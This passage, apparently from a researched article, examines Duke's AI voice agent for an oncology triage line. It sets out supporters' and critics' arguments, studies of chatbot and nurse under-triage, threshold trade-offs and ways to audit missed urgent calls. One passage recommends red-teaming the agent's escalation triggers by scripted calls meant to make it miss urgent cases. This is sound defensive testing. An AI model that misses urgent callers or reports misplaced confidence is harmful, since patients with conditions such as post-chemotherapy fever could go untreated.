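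Kouper's software would help with another weak point, the missing date of the last dose. It combines a patient's visits to hospitals, clinics and home-care services into one history and exchanges data with electronic health records. With access to the chart, an agent could see that the woman had chemotherapy ten days ago and that Thursday's visit includes a blood test. The pilot almost certainly ran without the combined product because the purchase is so recent. Sage may have had access to charts anyway, because Ellipsis Health offers a customised connection to Epic, a widely used record system, according to its product sheet *the AI Care Manager for Salesforce Agentforce Health*.

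The table compares these features with Yesil's account of the Duke line.

| Feature | Who describes it for Sage | In Yesil's account of Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a patient's answers | Greenspace Health | yes, as intake |
| Filtering out non-clinical requests | Yesil | yes |
| Structured triage questions | Ellipsis Health | not mentioned |
| Analysis of vocal cues | Ellipsis Health, HealthEdge | not mentioned |
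| Connection to patient records | Ellipsis Health, Pennic | not mentioned |

Duke may use any of the features in the last three rows. Without the triage questions, the agent would mainly take notes and decide whether a call is clinical, and nurses would make every other judgement about urgency. In the woman's case, the agent's decision is the most important one. It also isn't clear what happens after the agent classes a request as non-clinical. If a human scheduler rings the woman back, she may mention the chills again. If the agent moves the appointment itself, she might not speak to anyone at Duke until the new date.

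## What supporters and critics say

The call from the woman with chills, which sounds administrative but isn't, shows where people disagree about voice agents. Supporters would rather she speak to an agent immediately than wait on hold behind callers who want to move appointments. Before a hospital relies on an agent, patient-safety specialists want to know how often it gets callers like her to a nurse. Nurses' unions think she should talk to a nurse from the start. Yesil wrote about Duke's line, but most of the others were discussing AI in healthcare generally, or other employers, so applying their arguments to Duke takes some interpretation.

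### Keep nurses for the calls that need them

According to Yesil, oncology nurses spend hours on scheduling and administrative calls, so patients with serious side effects wait longer. The agent could therefore help even callers who go straight to a nurse, such as those with a fever, because fewer people would be ahead of them in the queue. Yesil also sees an advantage in the hospital not having to hire anyone.

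When Ellipsis Health announced its link with Clearstep, it argued that overstretched teams can't triage every concern around the clock, so some urgent patients go unnoticed and others go to the emergency department unnecessarily. Fierce Healthcare quotes an example from the company's website, the Friday "tuck-in" calls that patients love but hospitals often drop first when they are short of staff. Without an agent, those calls probably wouldn't be made. But people were already answering Duke's line, so the agent there has to do better than they did.

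Hal Paz, a doctor and former health system chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that Sage helps clinicians "practice at the top of their license", meaning they spend their time on work that only they are qualified to do. Paz has an interest in Ellipsis's success because he works for Khosla Ventures, which has invested in the company. His point still holds for rescheduling appointments, which doesn't require a nursing licence.

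Supporters also value consistency. HealthEdge promises "a more consistent member experience" in *Scale Member Engagement with Sage, the AI-Powered Virtual Nurse*, a data sheet for health insurers. An agent can ask every caller about fever in the same words, while a nurse may skip the question at the end of a busy day. This consistency only helps if the agent's list includes the right questions.

*Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) reports on a company that pairs AI-supported triage with oncology-trained nurses. The chief executive of a large Texas practice said its partnership with the company had grown to include patients receiving CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. These patients can become dangerously ill within days, so the practice evidently trusts the arrangement.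 John Elliott of Reimagine Care divides the work into five steps: capture, understand, prioritise, act and document. He thinks a service that does only some of them loses part of the benefit. Duke's agent captures the details and does some of the prioritising, but a nurse still has to act on them.

Cheville, a doctor at the Mayo Clinic, told the clinic's news service that automated symptom monitoring could extend supportive care "beyond the clinic walls". This followed a trial in which two or three care managers, and one doctor working a fifth of their time, supported more than 50,000 participants. Byrne, a nurse who manages generative AI products at Mayo, spoke to oncology nurses at their society's annual congress about the opportunities and risks of AI, and stressed that cancer care has to stay centred on people (Byrne, 2026, *AI Tools May Support, But Not Replace, Oncology Nursing Care*).

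Commure, which sells voice agents, says in *What AI Voice Agents for Healthcare Actually Handle* that agents can reliably handle rescheduling, but warns that they perform worse on calls that need clinical judgement. That fits the idea of leaving simple calls to software, although the call from the woman with chills would also begin as a request to reschedule.

### Measure the urgent calls first

Yesil also partly shares this view. He judges AI triage by whether it flags critical symptoms faster without misclassifying urgent cases, and gives the example of a low-grade fever in a patient on chemotherapy.

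ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, has made the same argument about AI tools in general. Schluth, who works there, summarised a February 2025 panel at which his colleague Francisco Rodriguez-Campos said hospitals should ask, "Does the AI solution work better than the previous process?" To answer that, a hospital has to measure the old process before replacing it. Duke would need to know how many urgent callers its staff missed before the pilot and how many the agent misses now. Locations still waiting for the agent could supply that baseline until they switch to it.

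Another panellist, Christie Bergerson, warned that an AI tool's performance can drift as patients and working practices change. She also warned about people who trust a tool too much: "A bad pairing can be worse than either alone." A nurse who has read two hundred accurate summaries may not question the next one. ECRI therefore wants hospitals to record near misses as well as injuries, though it concedes that staff may not realise when AI played a part. ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* reports that 7% of attendees at a webcast on AI risks knew of an incident at their facility in which AI might have contributed to actual or potential harm. These attendees probably look out for such incidents more than most people, so 7% is a poor estimate for hospitals in general.

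ECRI also ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. That ranking has limited relevance to Duke because, as the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* (2026) explains, ECRI tested only general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, not those designed for health. The ninth item in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, technology that hospitals introduce in a way that leads to unsafe clinical workflows, is more relevant. Even a good agent could be part of an unsafe workflow if it sent patients to a callback queue that nobody checked for an hour.

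ECRI also recommends telling patients about the AI, getting their consent and letting them opt out. These are among the 14 ECRI recommendations listed in the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). ECRI wrote them for diagnosis. On a phone line, the equivalent would be connecting callers to a nurse when they ask for one.

Clinicians who study triage have called for outside testing. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, under-triaged more than half of the emergencies researchers gave it. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who wasn't involved, said, "Independent evaluation should be routine, not optional." The researchers add that updates may change a model's performance, so a hospital would need to keep testing it.

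Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI*, are more specific about what to test. Their voice AI taskforce had members from companies, universities and clinical informatics. It wants hospitals to check the agent's transcripts, give it a mandatory checklist for each conversation and look for differences between demographic groups. It also wants them to "red-team" the escalation triggers by deliberately trying to make the agent miss an urgent case. For example, a tester could call Duke's agent fifty times, mention chills in passing each time and count how many calls reached a nurse.

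The taskforce also asks for a sensible balance between recall and precision. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of escalated callers who are urgent. If an agent escalates 200 callers and 40 of them are urgent, its precision is 20%. A hospital has to decide how many unnecessary escalations it will accept to avoid one missed fever.

Duke has set itself a similar standard. Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* describes a review in which reviewers ask of each tool, "does it actually reduce workload without introducing errors?" The tool must also perform well on Duke's own patient data, and Duke doesn't go ahead with it if the answers aren't clear. The pilot's routing figures are relevant to the workload part of the question. Since Duke is going ahead, its reviewers presumably also saw evidence on errors that satisfied them.

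### A sick caller should reach a nurse

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, has been the most prominent critic of AI in nursing. National Nurses United (2026) reports that one of its members, the nurse Hannah Drummond, sat on the AI Leadership Council in North Carolina, Duke's home state, and cast the only vote against the council's recommendations. The union wants proof that AI is safe and effective before hospitals use it on patients, and it wants nurses to have the right to override it.

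National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* argues that software often misses signs a nurse would notice, such as the smell of a patient's breath, skin tone or demeanour. Only demeanour is relevant on a triage line, because a nurse on the phone can't smell or see the patient either. The nurse may hear a pause before "I'm fine", or a husband in the background correcting the answer. The union also insists that nurses must provide care in person, which taken literally would rule out nurse phone lines too.

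The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) illustrates what a nurse can hear on a call. A nurse at Kaiser, a large health system based in California, took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse first thought the woman was suicidal, then realised she was in shock and needed someone to talk to. But the nurse held back from comforting her because she feared a longer call would lower her own monthly performance score.

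Seven current and former Kaiser nurses told The Markup that managers criticise them for calls of more than 15 minutes. Kaiser denies using average call length to assess staff. The nurses also said that they used to have about ten minutes between calls but now get 30 seconds or less when lines are busy, and that the pace can make them miss important cues. They rarely learn what happens after a call, so they can't say whether patients were harmed. A public records request in 2024 found no patient complaints to the state regulator about the length of Kaiser's calls.

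Critics also fear for nurses' jobs. Striking nurses in New York carried signs that read "Ask for a real nurse". *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) compares a healthcare agent that costs $9 an hour with a registered nurse's wage of roughly $40. At that wage, the 7,200 hours Duke's agent is projected to save would be worth about $288,000 a year. Duke could have nurses spend those hours on sicker patients or cut them from its budget.

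A dispute over mental health care shows where unions think this could lead. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW, 2026) complained to regulators in July that Kaiser had introduced fully autonomous triage for mental health patients in Northern California, based on a digital questionnaire. A Kaiser spokesperson told News From The States that licensed clinicians make all triage decisions and that technology only supports them.

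The American Nurses Association takes a milder position than the unions. It convened nursing leaders in April 2026, and its *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing* summarizes their conclusion that AI may inform nurses' judgement but nurses must remain the accountable decision-makers. This seems to allow an agent to ask the intake questions. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) describes a stricter principle, that nurses should have the final authority in all care decisions. If Duke's agent files a patient's call under scheduling and no nurse looks at it, the agent has in effect made a care decision. To meet the association's principle, a nurse would probably have to review at least the calls in which the patient mentioned a symptom.

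### What nurses and patients think

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. The table gives some results from National Nurses United's announcement.

| Answer | Who it applies to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't trust the employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | all respondents | 60% |
| Own assessment doesn't match the computer's rating of how ill patients are | nurses whose employers use such ratings | 69% |
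| Automated handover reports don't match own assessment | nurses whose employers use such reports | 48% |
| Can't change a computer's risk or outcome score | nurses whose facilities use such scores | 40% |

The handover result matters most for Duke because an agent's intake summary is a kind of handover. Jeff Breslin, a hospital nurse and union officer, said he had seen automated reports leave out that a patient had an extremely weakened immune system. On a cancer line, that omission could lead to an emergency being treated as a routine call. But only about 12% of respondents, roughly 280 nurses, had AI-assisted handovers. Nurses who dislike AI may also have been more likely to reply, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the computer was right. The software has also changed a great deal since the survey.

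Nurses who distrust how their employer uses AI may not object to the software itself. Pa Vue, one of the Kaiser nurses, told The Markup that she had no objection to AI that benefits patients. She objected to a tool Kaiser tested in 2024 that graded nurses' empathy and tone of voice. Nurses at Duke might welcome the agent if it gave them more time with each patient, but resent it if managers used the call recordings to score them.

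The most useful survey would ask cancer patients whether they would rather speak to an agent now or a nurse in twenty minutes, with separate questions for calls about prescriptions and calls about fevers. If both were available immediately, most people would presumably prefer the nurse, so asking about that choice would be less informative.

### How they answer each other

Supporters can tell the unions that patients who call a line staffed only by nurses may not reach one right away, since many callers already wait for a callback. They can tell patient-safety specialists that delays can also harm patients, and that a hospital that never counted the fevers its staff missed has little basis for assuming an AI agent would miss more.

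National Nurses United disputes the premise that nurses are scarce. Deborah Burger, its president at the time of the survey, said that 1.3 million licensed nurses were choosing not to work and that better conditions would bring them back. Critics could also point to improvements that don't need AI. According to Cleveland Clinic, one of its health centres had 1,054 incoming calls in the month before it reorganised nurse triage and 663 two months later, a fall of 37%. The comparison covers one site and two single months, so chance or the season may explain some of the fall.

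The unions and the patient-safety specialists agree that AI should be tested before use. In Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, Michelle Mahon of National Nurses United dismissed claims that AI improves safety as "not grounded in any type of evidence whatsoever". If an agent passed testing, the approach of ECRI, a patient-safety organization, would allow a hospital to use it with monitoring, but the union would still object if the hospital employed fewer nurses as a result.

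The case for measurement also applies to nurses. The Kaiser nurses describe nurses who are rushed and sometimes miss things, so a hospital can't assume that a human nurse is safer.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the agent recognises urgent callers, whether the time it saves is used to care for patients or to cut payroll, and who is accountable for its mistakes.

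## Whether automated intake recognises urgent callers

Neither account of Duke's pilot reports how many urgent callers the agent failed to put through to a nurse. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other systems, most of which had a different task. Typically, a chatbot is given a description of a patient and asked to choose one of four or five levels of care. Duke's agent mainly has to decide whether a nurse should take the call now. It can also be more cautious, because an unnecessary transfer takes a few minutes of a nurse's time rather than sending someone to hospital. But a chatbot in a test is told about a medical problem from the start, whereas Duke's agent may have to notice one during a call about something else, as with the woman with chills, who rang about an appointment.

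### Tests on written cases

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the ChatGPT Health study that Mount Sinai announced. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, they used 60 cases written by clinicians, and three doctors independently rated the urgency of each. The researchers presented every case in 16 versions, for 960 answers. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy said the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes but struggled with less obvious ones.

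The 52% is based on only four of the 60 cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked the released data and found that the emergency department was the single acceptable answer in only those four. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers in total. ChatGPT Health set the urgency too low in 33 of them, including 28 about asthma. OpenAI told Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

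Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the same 60 cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompts, the models under-triaged the four emergencies in 8 of 48 answers, or 17%. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models reply in their own words, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patients' wording but required a one-letter answer, the rate was 21%.

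Most of that difference comes from how the researchers scored replies such as "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse". They counted these as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and therefore as misses. Being seen the same day may be good enough for a person with asthma who can still speak in full sentences, and a doctor who audited some of the replies thought so. It isn't good enough for someone with a fever after chemotherapy, who should get antibiotics within an hour of reaching hospital. If Duke's agent handled that call the same way, the patient might wait until the afternoon for a callback. So a strict score makes more sense for a cancer line than for the asthma cases.

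The models also did worse without measurements. They gave acceptable free-text answers to 85% of the cases that included data such as vital signs or blood results, but only 73% of those with symptoms alone. Callers can rarely offer more than a temperature. However, 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model hadn't been given, such as a glucose reading, and an agent on the phone can ask for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) likewise points out that a test of one reply can't show whether a system changes its advice when the patient reveals more.

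Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, made a language model follow phone nurses' guidelines instead of relying on its own judgement. The model, GPT-5.2, picks one of 314 guidelines and answers each of that guideline's questions with yes or no. A fixed rule then assigns the level of care linked to the most urgent question answered yes. The researchers tested this on 566 invented notes like those a nurse writes during a call, with a median length of 81 words.

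| How GPT-5.2 chose the level of care | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own knowledge | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| After reading the right guideline | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| By answering the guideline's questions one by one | 95% | 4% | 2% |

On 50 of the notes, the full system got 98% right and a panel of five expert triage nurses got 94.4%, a difference of about two notes. The test also suited the system, because the company that publishes the guidelines wrote the notes. On two sets of cases from other researchers, the system got only 41% and 58% right, and clinical experts judged that those cases lacked details a nurse would have asked about.

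The system also treats anything missing from the note as absent. If the note records only that a woman wants to move Thursday's appointment, the system treats her as having no chills. Its accuracy therefore depends on someone else having already done the intake well, and Duke has given that work to its agent.

*The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini and OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical questions, on 20 invented cases of side effects from cancer treatment. Three consultants had agreed on a UKONS colour for each case. All three chatbots recognised every red case. Their mistakes came at the lower levels, such as failing to tell an amber patient to expect a follow-up within 24 hours. This is encouraging, because it suggests that general chatbots can already recognise which side effects are dangerous. But the chatbots worked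 from complete written descriptions, and none of the patients was calling for a reason other than side effects.

### Tests with real people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much it matters that people leave things out. They gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out. Some participants could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for help, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no more often than the control group.

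The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at getting information from people. Duke's agent also has an advantage over a chatbot that waits for the user to lead, because it can ask every caller the same questions. Some participants got good advice but didn't follow it, which matters less when the agent transfers the call itself. Missing information is still a problem on any line, however, because someone who doesn't connect her chills with her chemotherapy has no reason to mention them. In *Analyzing New Research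 on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji concluded from this study and the one on ChatGPT Health that human clinicians were still better at real-world triage.

Healthdirect, Australia's national health advice service, has used automated triage with real patients on a much larger scale. Its software, from Infermedica, calculates probabilities from symptoms and risk factors. Healthdirect's *Research publications* lists a May 2025 article about it by Bettina McMahon and Daniel McInerney, with The New England Journal of Medicine as the publisher. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian evaluation, possibly the one in that article. The evaluation found less over-triage than with the previous system but didn't examine whether people followed the advice or what happened to them.

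A later paper covered 1.55 million uses of the software between April 2023 and March 2025. Nurses also triaged the cases for the evaluation, and The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds* reports that they agreed with 83.3% of the software's recommendations. When they disagreed, they usually chose a more urgent level. The researchers, from Healthdirect and Infermedica, suggested that nurses may have picked up distress that the software couldn't, but also allowed that the software may have been wrong.

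In up to one case in six, a nurse wanted the patient to get more urgent care than the software had advised. Many of these changes may have been minor, such as from self-care to an ordinary appointment. The result still matters for Duke because in Australia a nurse was there to correct the software, while a caller whom Duke's agent marks for scheduling may not speak to a nurse.

Cotte and colleagues studied 1,470 adults who used Ada Health's symptom checker in the app of a Portuguese hospital group. Doctors later reviewed 385 of the non-emergency visits and judged that the software had given the most appropriate advice on urgency in 77% of them. But the researchers had told participants not to use the software in an emergency, so the study included few of the patients a triage line most needs to identify.

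A tool at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California comes closer to Duke's task. It reads what patients type when they ask for care and connects them to a nurse if they seem to have an emergency. AMA's *Intuitive AI portal “drives” patients where they need to go* gives the example of a patient who writes about chest pain. Almost any system should catch that, so a better test would be a patient who asks for a new appointment and mentions in passing that she feels shivery.

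Results from voice agents on real calls are often about workload. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes an agent in the primary care call centres of WellSpan, a health system. The agent handled more than half of all appointments scheduled by phone, and fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it, so patients will evidently use such an agent. But by these measures, a call in which a woman with chills moved her appointment would count as a success, even if the agent missed that she might need urgent care.

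### How often nurses miss urgent callers

Nurses miss urgent callers too, though estimates of how often vary widely. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a systematic review in which phone triage outside office hours was safe for 97% of all patients and 89% of those with highly urgent problems. In studies of high-risk groups, it was safe for 46%. The article also cites a study of general practitioners' cooperatives in which nurses set the urgency too low for 19% of patients.

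Much of the variation in error rates comes from what researchers count as a mistake. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* used raters who scored calls on a seven-point scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage. They found moderate or severe under-triage in 3.7% of nurses' calls and 7.3% of general practitioners' calls. Nurses under-triaged less partly because they were more cautious, and their risk of over-triage was about twice that of general practitioners.

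The Medical Republic's article lists these two figures alongside 2.2% for Infermedica's software, but the three can't be ranked against each other. The 2.2% is the share of cases in which the software's advice was one level less cautious than expected, while the other two figures leave out mild errors and depend on raters' opinions. The software's lower figure therefore doesn't show that it is safer than either profession.

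For the Dutch study *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, people posing as patients rang 17 out-of-hours centres with rehearsed problems, and no staff noticed. The staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls. On average, they asked only 21% of the questions that the researchers considered obligatory, which an agent can easily improve on. The problems were of low or moderate urgency, which triage staff tend to judge less accurately than emergencies, so the 41% figure would be far too high for callers who can't breathe.

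Doctors also often disagree with nurse lines. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, emergency doctors reviewed 15,196 calls in which a nurse line's software had recommended a level of care. They raised the urgency in 10% and lowered it in 34%. The software had recommended immediate care for 73% of these callers, which left the doctors little room to raise the urgency, so the 10% may understate how often its recommendations were not urgent enough.

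Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, examined under-triaged calls to a Danish out-of-hours service. They linked the errors to poor communication and to patients describing their symptoms in unusual ways. A language model may recognise more descriptions of a fever than any one nurse does. But it could also misjudge unusual descriptions, particularly if the speech recogniser has already replaced an unusual word with a common one.

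The figure closest to sensitivity is the 89% for highly urgent patients. The agent's sensitivity can't be compared directly with that figure, because the agent screens callers before the nurse does and either can miss an urgent case. If the agent put through 95% of urgent callers and nurses then handled 89% of those safely, only about 85% would get safe care overall. Duke's old system had a similar weakness, because a quarter of calls didn't go straight to a nurse, and some of those callers were presumably urgent.

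### Moving the threshold

Suppose a line gets 1,000 calls a week, of which 30 are urgent, and automated intake catches 95% of the urgent ones. It would miss 1.5 urgent calls a week, or 78 a year. If 260 calls go straight to nurses, as in Duke's pilot, 28.5 of them are urgent and 231.5 are not. The line therefore sends about 24% of its 970 non-urgent calls straight to nurses to catch most of the urgent ones.

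An agent could make this choice by giving each call an urgency score and putting through every call above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more urgent callers but sends more non-urgent callers to nurses. The table shows how this might work on the invented line. It assumes that the scores of urgent and non-urgent callers follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the figures above.

| Urgent callers caught | Missed per year | Calls straight to nurses per week | Extra calls per additional urgent caller caught |
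|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 156 | 164 | |
| 95% | 78 | 260 | 64 |
| 98% | 31 | 400 | 155 |
| 99% | 16 | 504 | 347 |

Each further gain in sensitivity takes more nurse time per additional urgent caller found. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 98% would find 47 more urgent callers a year, and nurses would take 155 extra calls for each. At ten minutes per call, that is about 26 hours of nurse time per urgent caller. Going from 98% to 99% would take about 58 hours for each. These figures are upper limits, because some of the extra callers would have reached a nurse later anyway.

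Twenty-six hours of work to find one more patient with a possibly fatal infection seems well worth it. The higher setting would also keep most of the agent's benefit. If 750 of the 1,000 calls used to go straight to nurses, the agent diverts 490 of them at the lower setting and 350 at the higher one. Direct routing would have fallen from 75% to 40% instead of 26%.

The harm from a missed urgent call depends on whether a nurse calls back, and how soon. A nurse who calls back within twenty minutes can correct most mistakes. If nobody calls back, the patient has to notice that she is getting worse. A hospital with a fast callback queue can therefore accept a higher threshold for flagging a call as urgent than one with a slow queue.

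Human dispatchers face the same trade-off between catching urgent cases and screening out the rest. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* cites a review of ambulance dispatch in which dispatchers put between 78% and 95.6% of time-critical cases in the most urgent category. The share of other cases they correctly kept out ranged from 83.8% down to 15.4%, and at the low end, most patients who didn't need the fastest ambulance got one.

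Developers can make a voice agent cautious in more than one way. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* describes Dora, an agent that phones patients after cataract surgery and asks about symptoms such as pain and reduced vision. If Dora has low confidence in its interpretation of an answer, it asks the patient to repeat or rephrase it, up to twice. It can also record a symptom as inconclusive, and its developers deliberately set cautious thresholds for flagging a concern. A cancer line could transfer callers to a nurse whenever their answer about fever is inconclusive.

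How well a threshold works depends on the score it uses, and a language model's own statement of confidence may be a poor one. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in almost all their answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. Newer models may be better at this. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models that could ask for information before rating a patient's urgency. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they put a patient from the top two of five urgency levels into the bottom two. A hospital could send such low-confidence calls to a nurse, but it would first have to check that the pattern holds for its own patients and for the model its agent uses. Ellipsis hasn't named the model that Sage uses.

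Better information can reduce both under-triage and over-triage. When Janiszewski and colleagues had GPT-5.2 work through the guidelines, under-triage fell from 10% to 4% and over-triage fell from 44% to 2%. Knowing the date of the last dose could similarly help Duke's agent put through a caller with chills ten days after chemotherapy without also putting through every patient with a cold.

### Why a small pilot can't settle it

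Suppose Duke had checked 100 urgent calls in its pilot and the agent had caught all of them. The true miss rate could still be about 3%. An agent that misses 3% of urgent callers has just under a 5% chance (0.97^100) of catching 100 in a row, so by the usual standard of 95% confidence, 100 successes rule out only miss rates above about 3%. On the invented line, which gets 1,560 urgent calls a year, a 3% miss rate means about 47 missed callers a year.

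As a rule of thumb, if no urgent calls are missed, the upper limit on the miss rate is three divided by the number of urgent calls. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 urgent calls with no misses. The hypothetical line would take ten weeks to receive that many, and a pilot at one location with an eighth of the calls would take about a year and a half.

The same arithmetic applies to the published studies. Even if all 20 of the gynaecological cancer cases had been red, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. Testing three chatbots doesn't raise the number of cases to 60, because all three were tested on the same 20. In the Portuguese study, doctors reviewed 29 people who had planned to go to an emergency department but chose less urgent care after using the software, and thought 27 had been right to stay away. Given the margin of error, the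 share who should have gone could be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

Comparing the agent with the old system takes even more calls. A hospital would need about 590 urgent calls under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that catches 95% of urgent callers and one that catches 98%. The hypothetical line would take about 20 weeks per system to receive that many. Collecting enough calls about fever alone would take far longer, given that the Ballarat clinic recorded only 18 fever contacts in three years.

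All this assumes that someone has looked for urgent callers the system missed. Staff running a pilot will learn of very few if they wait for complaints, because a patient who ends up in hospital on Saturday may not connect it with a call they made on Thursday about an appointment.

### How to audit the calls that nurses didn't get

To find the urgent calls that the agent missed, Duke would have to check the calls it didn't put through. The invented line has 740 of these a week, or 38,480 a year, and about one in 490 is urgent. Nurses could review a random sample and scale up the result to estimate the total missed.

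The nurses should listen to the recordings rather than read the agent's summaries, since a speech-recognition error may have removed the symptom from both the transcript and the summary. The organisers should mix in some unlabelled calls that the agent did put through, so that the nurses don't assume every call is routine. The nurses would judge each call by their usual protocol, and could grade any error on the seven-point scale from the out-of-hours study, so that a missed fever counts as more serious than a refill request that should have moved faster.

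If nurses spent five minutes on each of 2,000 calls, randomly sampled from across a year, the review would take about 167 hours and they would expect to find about four missed urgent callers. Scaling up four misses gives an estimate of 77 for the whole year, close to the true figure of 78. But with so few misses in the sample, the margin of error runs from about 21 to 197, so the agent could be catching anywhere from 88% to 99% of urgent callers. A sample this size would identify a bad agent but couldn't distinguish a good one from a very good one.

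The reviewers' mistakes could easily outnumber the real misses. If they wrongly called 1% of the routine calls urgent, they would report 20 false misses alongside the four real ones. A second nurse should therefore listen to every call that the first one flags, and a doctor could settle disagreements. Some mistakes will remain, since doctors also disagree with each other. When three senior doctors independently rated the Portuguese visits, they all agreed on only 89% of them.

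Hospital records can narrow the search for urgent calls that the agent missed. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared the triage of 98,946 calls in England with what patients did over the next 24 hours, including emergency visits and hospital admissions. Duke could run the same check on every call its agent held back, perhaps over three days, and have nurses listen to all those followed by an emergency visit or admission. Duke would still need the random sample. Some patients go to hospitals whose records Duke may not see, some get worse at home, and some emergencies have nothing to do with the call.

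Test callers could present rare cases on demand. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripted conversations in which the patient's answers are fixed in advance, so that a system can ask questions and every version can be tested on the same patient. With such scripts, Duke could test its agent on 300 callers reporting fever in a few days. Some callers should still be played by people, because when Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the models did better and the results only weakly matched those with people.

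Healthdirect did more testing before it relied on its software. It says it piloted the system on the helpline in one state in 2022 before using it nationally. Nurses also checked the software's results on the helpline for 12 months, according to Healthdirect's account of upgrading its online symptom checker. Duke could do the same at the next location to get the agent. For the first few months, the agent would handle intake and record where it would have sent each call, but a nurse would speak to every caller. Duke would lose the time savings during those months, but it would learn how many urgent callers the agent would have missed, and a nurse would be on the line to help them.

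An audit applies only to the version of the agent that answered those calls. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a symptom assistant from Verily and locked its configuration for the whole study. An agent in daily use will get new models and new questions. Duke could rerun the scripted calls before each update and keep the random sample going afterwards. Nurses could review each sampled call within a day, while there is still time to ring back an urgent patient the agent missed.

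## Whether the saved time improves care and nurses' work

When Duke's agent takes a rescheduling call, it helps sicker patients only if it frees the nurse who would have answered, the nurse spends that time on them, and the extra attention makes them better off. Researchers have studied some of these steps elsewhere, mostly with written messages and symptom questionnaires. There is good evidence that patients benefit when nurses hear about symptoms early. The evidence that AI gives staff more time is mixed, and hardly anyone has recorded how staff use the time saved.

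### Time spent checking the software's work

Many US health systems have tried software that drafts replies to patients' written messages. A clinician can then send, edit or discard each draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. Clinicians who had the drafts in their real inboxes used about 12% to 36% of them. In a study that included oncologists, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

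AI-drafted replies to patient messages often saved no time. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, access to drafts was associated with more time reading messages, no change in time replying, and longer replies. A Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed the stages separately. The table gives its median times in seconds (the medians don't add up to the total).

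| How the clinician replied | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Kept at least 10% of the draft | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Kept less than 10% of the draft | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who used a draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds reading. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance.

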